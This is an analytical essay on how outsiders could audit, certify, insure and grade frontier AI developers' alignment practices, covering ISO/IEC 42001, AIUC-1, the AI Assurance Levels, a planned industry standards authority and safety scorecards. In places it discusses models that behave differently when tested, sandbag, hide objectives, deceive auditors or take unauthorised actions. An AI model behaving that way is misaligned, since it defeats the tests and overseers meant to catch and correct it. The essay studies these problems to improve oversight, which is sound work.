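In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay associated with the Institute for Law & AI, Weil (2026) expects independent verification organisations to repeat the rating agencies' mistakes, because developers would typically choose and pay them. Advocates often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay and whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil replies that the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so manufacturers want a mark those buyers can trust. But much of the harm from a misaligned AI system would fall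 on people who never bought it. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so a verifier that lost one client could lose much of its income.

Changing who pays wouldn't remove all of this pressure, even if a charity covered an evaluator's entire budget. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators also need developers to keep giving them access to new models, and may avoid findings that would endanger that access.

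Standards for AI can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues write that most assessments examine harms from single uses of a system rather than extended ones. A certificate based on short conversations with a chatbot would reveal little about an agent that works unsupervised for days, even if the developer still met every requirement. Developers also change their systems without giving outsiders early access, and providers sometimes substitute a weaker version during busy periods without announcing it. An auditor may therefore not know whether customers are using the model it tested.

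According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often refuse to guarantee that they won't train on evaluators' materials, so a later model may do well on an alignment test partly because it was trained on the questions.

Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. The Gujarat plants could do something similar, because they knew when the auditor was coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. Unannounced visits work well against that, and an AI auditor could likewise use an ordinary customer account so that the developer couldn't give it special treatment. But the model might still detect a test because the scenario is artificial, without anyone at the company intending it to. That could mislead even an honest auditor, and a second auditor using similar tests would probably agree with the first. Paying auditors for accuracy only helps if somebody can find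 out whether they were right. Evidence from real use and from the model's internal computations is likely to help more with this problem than another change to the auditor's contract.

### Changing how auditors are chosen and paid

Disclosure is the mildest remedy. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers, and that people wait before moving between the two. Disclosure would help outsiders decide how much to trust a report, but it leaves the conflict of interest in place. In Gujarat, auditors kept producing unreliable information even though they, the regulator and the plants all knew that the system produced it.

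If issuers disclosed every rating they requested, investors could see when an issuer had dropped an agency, which could counter shopping. Disclosure would do less to counter catering, where all the agencies give the same inflated grade, so Griffin and colleagues also want agencies to publish their assumptions and any departures from their models. If an AI auditor published everything, developers could more easily train for its tests, so it might have to show some of its methods only to a supervising body.

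Assigning auditors, as in Gujarat, stops developers from shopping for them. It works best with many interchangeable auditors, which AI doesn't have. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety, and evaluators often specialise. Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception, had about 15 to 20 staff. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as would probably be the case in AI. A larger difficulty is that a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could give up a voluntary certificate, whereas Gujarat's plants faced closure if they refused an audit.

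*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would select and pay assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading developer. An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate assessors between companies. This resembles the Gujarat arrangement, but the money would still come from the industry, and the industry's trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start the fund. Companies could threaten to stop contributing if they disliked the results, which would be harder to do under a compulsory levy. Brundage and colleagues consider several such arrangements but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

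They do recommend a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The new body would have government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Weil objects that a government able to second-guess technical judgements about AI would have less need for private verifiers. The objection is serious, but it somewhat overstates the work involved, since Gujarat's back-checkers repeated only a fifth of the readings.

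For alignment, back-checks may not reveal whether a report was lenient. Suppose that a lenient report wins an auditor $2 million in future business and that a supervisor reviews one report in five. If a review always exposes leniency, a penalty above $10 million would deter it. If a review exposes it only one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed $100 million, which would bankrupt most evaluators.

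### Making insurers check

Weil would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would have a reason to judge the risk accurately, since they would have to pay claims if they underestimated it and would lose clients to competitors if they overestimated it. An insurer could employ the same experts as a verification organisation, make cover conditional on the developer fixing problems, and reassess the developer when it began a new frontier training run. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not have to judge whether a model was safe. UL began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, and American car insurers fund the crash tests that led manufacturers to strengthen their cars.

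Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* relays a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, described the technology as too much of a "black box". Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses, and that they can charge more when they have little evidence. A developer that was hard to evaluate would then pay a higher premium, giving it a reason to be more open.

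But insurers can price a risk without checking a customer's safety practices. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security. It also argues that insurers can't see which AI systems their customers run or whether the claimed controls exist. A commentary in Fortune (2026) treats verification as a precondition for an insurance market. If that is right, compulsory insurance would give someone a reason to pay for good alignment tests but wouldn't supply the tests.

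Catastrophes are the hardest risk to price, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its insurer could pay at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million. Alignment work that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss by only $5 million. A premium based on the insurer's own losses would therefore give the developer about 1 per cent of the incentive it should have.

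Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect such extreme risks and would keep public oversight for them. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. A 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs argues that this would lead developers to monitor one another and share alignment techniques. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes compulsory catastrophe bonds, for which investors rather than insurers would put up the money. Both ideas would put more money at stake, but the losses from a large enough disaster could still exceed that amount.

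Weil also answers that precautions against ordinary losses, such as containing models during tests and monitoring agents, largely protect against catastrophes too. This is plausible for containment and monitoring but less convincing for hidden objectives, which might cause no claims for years and so give an insurer no reason to charge more for them.

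## Certification schemes open to AI developers

A frontier developer can now get a certificate for its risk-management procedures, and a company that sells AI agents can get one linked to insurance. Neither certifies that a frontier model is aligned. The other schemes are still proposals or plans, although some are detailed enough to show what a stronger certificate would have to cover.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI risks. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. Its publisher, the AI Underwriting Company, is a start-up that combines certification with insurance. Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels, which grade how thorough an audit is. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes legal protection for developers certified by private bodies that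 the government has authorised. State legislators have since taken up versions of this idea that use certification by independent verification organisations (IVOs). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | AI Assurance Levels | Voluntary IVO certification | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Two international standards bodies | AI Underwriting Company | Auditors, using the proposed levels | Private bodies that government authorises | The authority |
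| Who checks | Private certification bodies | Outside auditors and testers | Independent auditors | The same private bodies | Approved auditors, perhaps the authority too |
| Who pays | The applicant | The applicant | Not settled, but not the developer from level 3 up | Probably the developer | Probably the industry |
| What they examine | Procedures for managing AI risk | An agent's safeguards and behaviour | One system at level 1, the whole company at higher levels | Whether the developer meets a heightened standard of care | Pre-release tests, incident reports and past pledges |
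| Renewal | Every three years, with yearly checks | Every year, with quarterly tests | Findings lapse when the system changes | Depends on the law | Undecided |
| Holders | Several frontier developers | Companies that sell agents | None, though auditors have run pilots at level 1 | None under Ball's proposal | None |
| Reward | Reassured business customers | Access to insurance | More trust from customers, insurers and governments | Protection from some lawsuits | Undecided |
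| Does it test alignment? | No | Partly: unauthorised actions | Partly, mainly from level 2 | Depends on the private body | Undecided |

### ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. According to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, the standard requires companies to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. A company chooses the controls that suit its own risks and has to justify leaving others out. Private certification bodies audit companies against the standard, and since 2025 a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for those bodies.

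An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might ask who approves the release of a new model, then look for a record that this person approved the last one. If the company's policy requires a deception test before release, the auditor can check that somebody ran it. But the standard doesn't specify the test, or what result should stop the release. A developer can therefore follow a weak policy and keep its certificate, much as chemical companies could pass a Responsible Care audit without reducing their pollution.

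CEPA names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. A certificate may not cover all of a company's AI work. Microsoft says its certificate covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, through which it offers models to business customers. IBM calls itself the first major open-source model developer to be certified.

OpenAI's certification status is a little less clear. Its security page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its accreditations. OpenAI explicitly claims certification for information security and privacy there, but for ISO/IEC 42001 it says that it maintains a management system under the standard. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which products its security and privacy audits cover and doesn't include ISO/IEC 42001. CEPA is probably right that OpenAI is certified, but a customer would need to see the certificate to know what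 the auditor examined.

CEPA calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark" because it shows nervous corporate customers that an outside auditor has examined a company's AI management. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who want a different kind of certificate, rate the standard as strong on assurance but give it their lowest rating for both market signal and impact. These views are compatible, because the certificate may help a supplier pass a bank's purchasing checks but can't help the bank choose between OpenAI and Anthropic if both have one. Once all the leading developers are certified, the certificate gives none of them a reason to do better than the others.

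ISO certification may still put smaller companies at a disadvantage. CEPA expects many companies to seek the ISO certificate and also follow a new European standard, published in July 2026, for providers of high-risk AI systems. Large companies can afford to do both, but small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors. The European standard will offer a stronger reward, though only for meeting the law and not for exceeding it. Once the European Commission formally recognises the standard, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act.

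### AIUC-1 and insurance for agents

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing what an AI system does. An auditor reviews the applicant's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent give harmful answers, reveal private data or take unauthorised actions. For example, they might try to persuade a customer-service agent to refund a purchase the customer never made.

The link to insurance gives the AI Underwriting Company an incentive that most certifiers lack to assess agents accurately. If it certifies unreliable agents, the insurers that cover them will pay more claims. Weil recommends a similar arrangement on a larger scale for frontier developers. However, the company also benefits from certifying more customers, which could make it more lenient.

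Tests for unauthorised actions are alignment tests in a limited sense. They check whether an agent stays within its operator's limits, but not whether the underlying model has a hidden objective. The certificate holder is often a company that built its agent on another company's model. If the agent fails, the certificate holder can restrict its tools or add a filter for bad outputs. These fixes may be sensible, but they don't change how the frontier developer trains the model. The developer would face some pressure only if companies started choosing models that made certification easier.

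### What each AI Assurance Level would establish

Brundage and colleagues designed their levels for audits of frontier developers. Some of these researchers work for organisations that could benefit from more demand for auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. The levels are still useful because their descriptions cover what an audit could miss as well as what it could find.

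| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, using several versions of a model and some internal information | Testers found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
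| 2. Moderate | Months, with partial access to model internals, records and staff | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release rule | Problems outside the sampled areas, and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years, with full access to models and decisions | The company has carried out no large training run in secret | Very sophisticated deception, and tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
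| 4. Very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Level 1 matches the best practice that Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026. In the more thorough outside assessments, evaluators had a few weeks to test a model, saw limited internal information, and took most of the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions wouldn't call this an audit. The conclusions of a Level 1 assessment go out of date quickly and reveal little about the rest of the company, including any models it uses only internally.

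Alignment practices become much easier to check at level 2. Auditors would repeat some of the developer's own tests, which could expose a company that published only its best results. They would inspect the model's internals for signs of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test. They would also compare written release rules with decision records and staff interviews, and confirm that the model they tested was the one customers were using. Brundage and colleagues expected this level to become practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets during audits and auditors standardised their methods.

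The main obstacle to level 3 is proving that the auditor has seen everything. A developer could show an auditor one carefully tested model while training another in secret. To rule this out, auditors want "compute accounting", which tracks how a company uses its computing power so that a large undisclosed training run would leave a gap in the records, but this is still technically difficult to do reliably. Auditors would also need a secure way to examine valuable models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a method that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

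The institutions for level 3 are also missing. Level 3 requires several accredited auditors, payment from someone other than the developer, and a supervising body that can inspect the audit. Level 4 adds checks on the chips, teams that don't depend on one another, and probably government involvement. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they described both dates as uncertain.

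Giving outsiders years of access to its most valuable secrets is probably a much bigger concern for a leading developer than the fees, which are unlikely to deter it. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed levy would raise more from a large company than even the highest level is likely to cost. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the new organisation's plans to run audit pilots. AVERI doesn't intend to become a large auditor itself, so other organisations would have to supply most of the staff.

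A higher level mainly protects against deception by the company rather than by the model. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain even at level 3. If nobody has a good test for hidden objectives, a very thorough audit can confirm that the developer ran its tests honestly, but those tests could still miss a hidden objective. Greater access would help researchers develop and apply better tests, but a level 3 or 4 certificate wouldn't by itself show that a model was aligned.

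### Legal protection in return for certification

Ball proposed a legal reward for certification, which wouldn't depend on customers. A developer could choose to be overseen by a private body that checks whether it meets a "heightened standard of care". In return, the law would protect it from tort claims (lawsuits over injury or damage) when customers misused its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue the criminal but not the developer.

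The private body would oversee the whole company, because developers change their models so often that a certificate for one model would not stay useful for long. Government could authorise several such bodies, which would compete on cost, standards and methods of checking. Ball includes safeguards to stop them from competing by lowering their standards. These are necessary because other certifiers have been lenient with the clients that chose and paid them.

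Ball wants governance to encourage work on alignment, among other safeguards. A private body could also help developers share safety research that they might not share directly for fear of breaking competition law. That could improve alignment even if the certificate attracted no customers.

But the protection covers misuse, so it is worth much more to developers that fear lawsuits over what their customers do than to those mainly concerned that their models might cause harm without being misused. This limit is also useful, because developers would remain liable for harms that don't involve misuse and keep their existing reason to prevent them.

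The original 2025 version of California's SB 813, which did not pass that year, would have offered broader protection. It would have let a developer certified by a state-designated private body use its certificate in its defence against claims of personal injury or property damage.

Broader protection isn't necessarily better for alignment. Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million a year in claims over misuse and $20 million over harm its models cause without being misused. An alignment practice costing $8 million would halve the second amount, saving $10 million, so the developer has a reason to adopt it even without a certificate. Under Ball's proposal, it would still save the $10 million. If certification instead blocked both kinds of claim, the practice would save a certified developer nothing. A profit-seeking developer would then keep the practice only if the certifier required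 it and could tell whether the developer was complying. With a check that couldn't tell, certification would lead the developer to drop a useful practice. (These figures are only illustrative, and a defence that a court could reject would weaken the incentive less than complete immunity.)

California's legislature later passed a bill with the same number, and Connecticut has chosen a pilot. These schemes are voluntary, unlike the mandatory verification in the FRONTIER Act.

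A pilot could test the central assumption behind all of these proposals, that a private verifier can distinguish careful developers from careless ones. For alignment, it would help to record each applicant's deception tests and release rules before it applies, then track what changes. The number of volunteers would show whether developers wanted the legal benefit, but not whether they had changed their practices to earn it.

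### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. OpenAI had already confirmed that they were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By early December there had been no report of a launch.

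The most detailed account of the authority is 李's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The authority would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, set out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary pledges, and decide who is qualified to audit them. The last two functions could make up for the White House accord's vagueness about outside assessors.

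The working group hasn't decided whether the authority should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some members doubt that it has enough resources. Candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both have relevant expertise, but Christiano's board seat would raise a question about his independence. Some candidates had not yet been approached when the report came out.

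Membership is also undecided. The authority would write the criteria for which models need assessment. The planners don't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

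李 reports that some people in the industry fear the authority will create a barrier to entry that protects its founders, with open-weight developers shut out of writing the standards. Ball's discussion of open models shows how this might happen unintentionally. Companies that run their models on their own servers can monitor how customers use them, but open-weight developers often can't, and their users can also remove safeguards. A standard that required monitoring would therefore favour the three founders. Such a requirement might be sensible for very dangerous models, but it would exclude an open-weight developer however good its alignment work was.

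The best reply to the complaints about cost and control is that the standards would apply to very few companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both want rules for the small class of models that could cause catastrophic harm, not a broad crackdown on AI. Leaving less capable models out of the first round would also spare their developers the immediate cost. The reply is weaker on control, because a company excluded at the start could later have to follow standards that its competitors wrote without it.

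The founders have modelled the authority on FINRA, the brokerages' self-regulator, but it would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. According to a Lawfare article, organisations like FINRA differ from voluntary self-regulation in having legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, none of which the Frontier Model Forum, the existing industry group, has. The Standards Authority wouldn't have government oversight either, and Stan notes that the plan doesn't set out its enforcement powers. Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, consider a FINRA-style body a reasonable option, but theirs would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Without similar supervision, a developer that disliked a finding might leave.

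The companies do not appear to have designed the authority to avoid regulation. Hassabis's original proposal included federal oversight, and Amodei wanted a government agency that could block a model's release. According to 李, the companies turned to self-regulation after a White House plan stalled, partly because Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved. Once it existed, the authority could still weaken the case for a law, but it could also give government tested standards to adopt.

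### Whether certification has changed alignment work

Convincing evidence that certification strengthens alignment practices would be a developer that added a deception test, or delayed a release, because it would otherwise have been denied a certificate. CEPA's account of ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't include such a case. The closest is a comment by Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, that standards had given it "structure around AI-specific risk management, data security, and privacy". This suggests that the standard changed how the company organised its work. But Synthesia isn't a frontier developer, Voica was describing his own company, and none of the benefits he mentioned was about alignment.

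Announcements by certificate holders are poor evidence that certification changes practice because they describe a company's safeguards without identifying which ones it added to pass. A developer could get certified mostly by documenting what it already did. Frontier developers also had large safety teams before ISO/IEC 42001 existed, so a link between certification and alignment research could easily be a selection effect.

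Pre-release tests by the British and American government institutes have a better record, since they led developers to fix problems. No certificate depended on those tests, which suggests that giving capable outsiders access can improve safety even without a commercial reward. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to work similarly, with developers able to fix problems before the auditor publishes its results.

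If a developer fixes problems during an audit, the audit becomes more useful but its effect is harder to see. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer skipped a deception test before using a model internally, and the developer changes its release process before the report comes out. If the auditor publishes only the final result, this developer will look the same as one that never skipped the test. Auditors could avoid this by publishing their initial findings and the company's changes, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

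## Outside grading of AI companies' pledges and practices

Most people who grade AI developers base their scores on what the companies publish, and sometimes on answers to a questionnaire, without seeing the internal records that an auditor would. A company's score can rise because it does more safety work, because it publishes more about work it already did, or because the graders changed their questions. Only the first would be evidence that grading or pledging strengthens alignment practices, so it matters which one caused the rise.

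### Scoring the White House pledges of 2023

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight safety promises from 15 AI companies, and Apple added its name in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to guard their model weights and to advance safety research. The White House set up no way of monitoring whether they did. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani tried to find out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

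The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording. To get credit for empowering its trust and safety team, for instance, a company had to identify the team and document its resources or authority. Only material the company itself had published by the end of 2024 counted. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the pledges were vague about, for example, what a company must do to "protect children".

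The average score was about 52 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13.

| Promise | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing safety information | 53% | 0 |
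| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Securing model weights | 17% | 11 |

(The average for model weights is 23 per cent in the detailed results, which give Palantir full marks, although the text lists it among the companies scoring zero.)

A low score doesn't always mean that a company broke its promise. A company might protect its weights well and say nothing about how, since a description could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the security indicators based on public information, so some disclosure is evidently possible. High scores can also mislead. Many companies got full marks for watermarking because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Those marks were worth up to four of the 30 points, or 13 percentage points.

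The scores are even less informative about alignment. Wang and colleagues gave 12 of the 16 companies, including Apple, the point for advancing AI safety research. They found only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose red-teaming covered every risk listed in the pledge, including a model's ability to copy itself. None of the 30 indicators covers testing for deception, so a developer could have scored 100 per cent without doing any.

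### Why early signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. The first group's two extra months can't explain much of that gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledges better, which would be a selection effect.

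Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, also scored much higher than the others, at 74 per cent against 41. This nearly repeats the comparison between early and later signatories, because the Forum's six members were the first seven signatories without Inflection, a chatbot company. Inflection scored 37 per cent, below the average for the later group. One company's score isn't conclusive, but it suggests that signing early didn't raise scores by itself. The Forum may have helped its members by publishing guidance on how to meet voluntary commitments, but Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024, so it had about seven months to influence their scores.

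Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so they couldn't measure what changed after it signed. Some of the credited practices predated the pledges. For example, OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the company made the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report within about six months of making a promise, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic already lists its commitments on a web page beside the actions it took, which makes checking easier, although a company can fill such a page with things it was already doing.

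### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices in general, not just their pledges. For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), its staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute published the average grades but kept the individual ones confidential.

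| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F |
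| *Number of indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

The three leaders have all improved since 2024, but most of the improvement came when the Institute cut its indicators from 42 to 33. None has moved up since December 2025.

Small changes in these grades mean very little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in July 2026 with an average of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If the six areas count equally, its average would have risen by 0.024, enough to keep the C+, had one reviewer graded it a full letter higher in one area. Meta's rise to D+ was almost as close, with an average of 1.32 when 1.3 was needed. xAI's fall was larger, leaving it with an average of 0.65, below the 1.0 needed for a D.

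DeepSeek's grade went from F to D and back to F within a year. A change in the evidence or in the reviewers' opinion of it seems at least as likely an explanation as practices that improved and then collapsed. The Future of Life Institute says the ratings of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai largely reflect Chinese regulation. To that extent, their grades measure legally required practices rather than voluntary ones.

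The area closest to alignment is "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping very capable AI under control. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in this area, Google DeepMind got a D, and every other company got an F. A company can raise its overall grade more easily in other areas. With equal weights, moving from D to B in information sharing would add a third of a point, the same as moving from F to C in existential safety, and publishing more documents is much easier than working out how to control a superhuman system.

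Anthropic also kept its C+ after weakening an important pledge. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) treated this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. Anthropic may have earned its grade through improvements elsewhere, such as its tests for scheming, which the Institute praised. Even so, a customer who looked only at the overall grade would not have known that Anthropic had weakened its pledge.

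The grades look more like a split market than competition on safety. The same three companies lead in every edition, and since December 2025 four of the five companies below them have slipped or stayed where they were. Meta is the exception, and the Institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework and rewards for outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks.

### The Transparency Index and companies that stopped taking part

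Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. It scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models and how those models are built and used. The index doesn't measure whether a model is aligned, but its history is useful because its organisers changed their method and their questions at different times.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | How the organisers got the information |
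|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Their own searches |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, their own searches for six |

The organisers kept the same 100 indicators for the 2024 edition but asked companies to submit reports. The average score rose by 21 points. Some of the increase came from grading a different set of companies, but the reports also gave companies a reason to disclose things that the researchers couldn't have found. This is the best example of a grader changing what AI companies do, though it only changed what they disclosed.

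The effect didn't last. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30 per cent of those contacted in 2025 did. Anthropic and Mistral, which had taken part before, didn't prepare reports that year. The organisers looked for the information themselves and scored the companies anyway.

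*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses rewritten indicators that ask companies for more, with the aim of making disclosures more useful. The 17-point fall in the average score therefore doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. A company that published exactly the same information in both years could have lost points.

Comparing individual companies helps, because they all faced the new questions. Nine companies appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions:

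- Mistral submitted no report in 2025 and lost 37 points.
- Anthropic submitted no report either, but lost fewer than 10.
- Meta submitted one and still lost 29, while OpenAI submitted one and lost 14.
- IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, gained points, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in any edition.

Refusing to take part can't explain all the losses, since Meta cooperated and lost far more than Anthropic. Harder questions can't easily explain them either, unless the new ones happened to concern things that Meta in particular didn't disclose. Meta probably became less open relative to the others. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and were the bottom two by 2025.

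Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on incentives across the industry. This suggests that IBM's score put little competitive pressure on its rivals. However, the four companies that sell only to businesses earned around five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they build their models, a possible sign that transparency has a commercial reward. Business customers may insist on such information, or these companies may have less to hide about their training data.

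### Comparing a company across different scorecards

A company's standing depends heavily on who grades it. OpenAI ranked first on the White House pledges and second on the AI Safety Index but scored poorly on transparency. IBM scored 95 for transparency but had met only 16 of the 30 White House indicators a year earlier. Meta moved up the Safety Index several months after its transparency score fell sharply. A developer with several scorecards to choose from can advertise the most favorable one, as bond issuers did with credit ratings.

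Even when two graders assess the same practice, it can be hard to tell whether a company improved. By the end of 2024, Meta had met the White House indicator for including AI systems in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute praised the programme for covering catastrophic risks. Meta may have expanded it in the 18 months between the two assessments. But Wang and colleagues checked only whether the programme included AI systems, so it would have earned the same point in 2024 even if it already covered catastrophic risks.

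The indicator for sharing safety information with governments has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models. More companies have since discussed government testing, but the terms are secret, so a grader using the same rule today might be unable to credit them.

### Whether grades have changed what developers do

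In presenting their results, none of the three groups names a developer that changed how it trains or tests its models and cited its grade as the reason. But a company that added a deception test because the Future of Life Institute gave it a D might not admit it, and would probably rather say it added the test because it cares about safety.

The Institute publishes advice on how each company could raise its grade with fairly modest effort, which makes any influence it has easier to detect. In July 2026 it told OpenAI to stop letting its leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of using models internally before using them widely. If OpenAI does both within a year, that will be some evidence that the advice mattered, although OpenAI's own staff may want the same changes. The advice to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai starts with publishing a safety framework, which could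 improve their grades even if it didn't affect their models.

Grades may influence developers more through campaigners and legislators than through competition for better grades. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Kogen of an older scorecard, on which the group Ranking Digital Rights scores technology and telecommunications companies for their respect for users' rights. Kogen drew on internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and found that the scorecard gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. AI scorecards could similarly help campaigners and legislators argue for stricter rules.

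### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks from their models by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This promise was easier for outsiders to check. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

Two of those seven companies still hadn't fully kept the promise more than a year after the deadline. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai had not published a framework as of June 2026, and the Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. Neither company seems to have faced any penalty beyond a bad grade.

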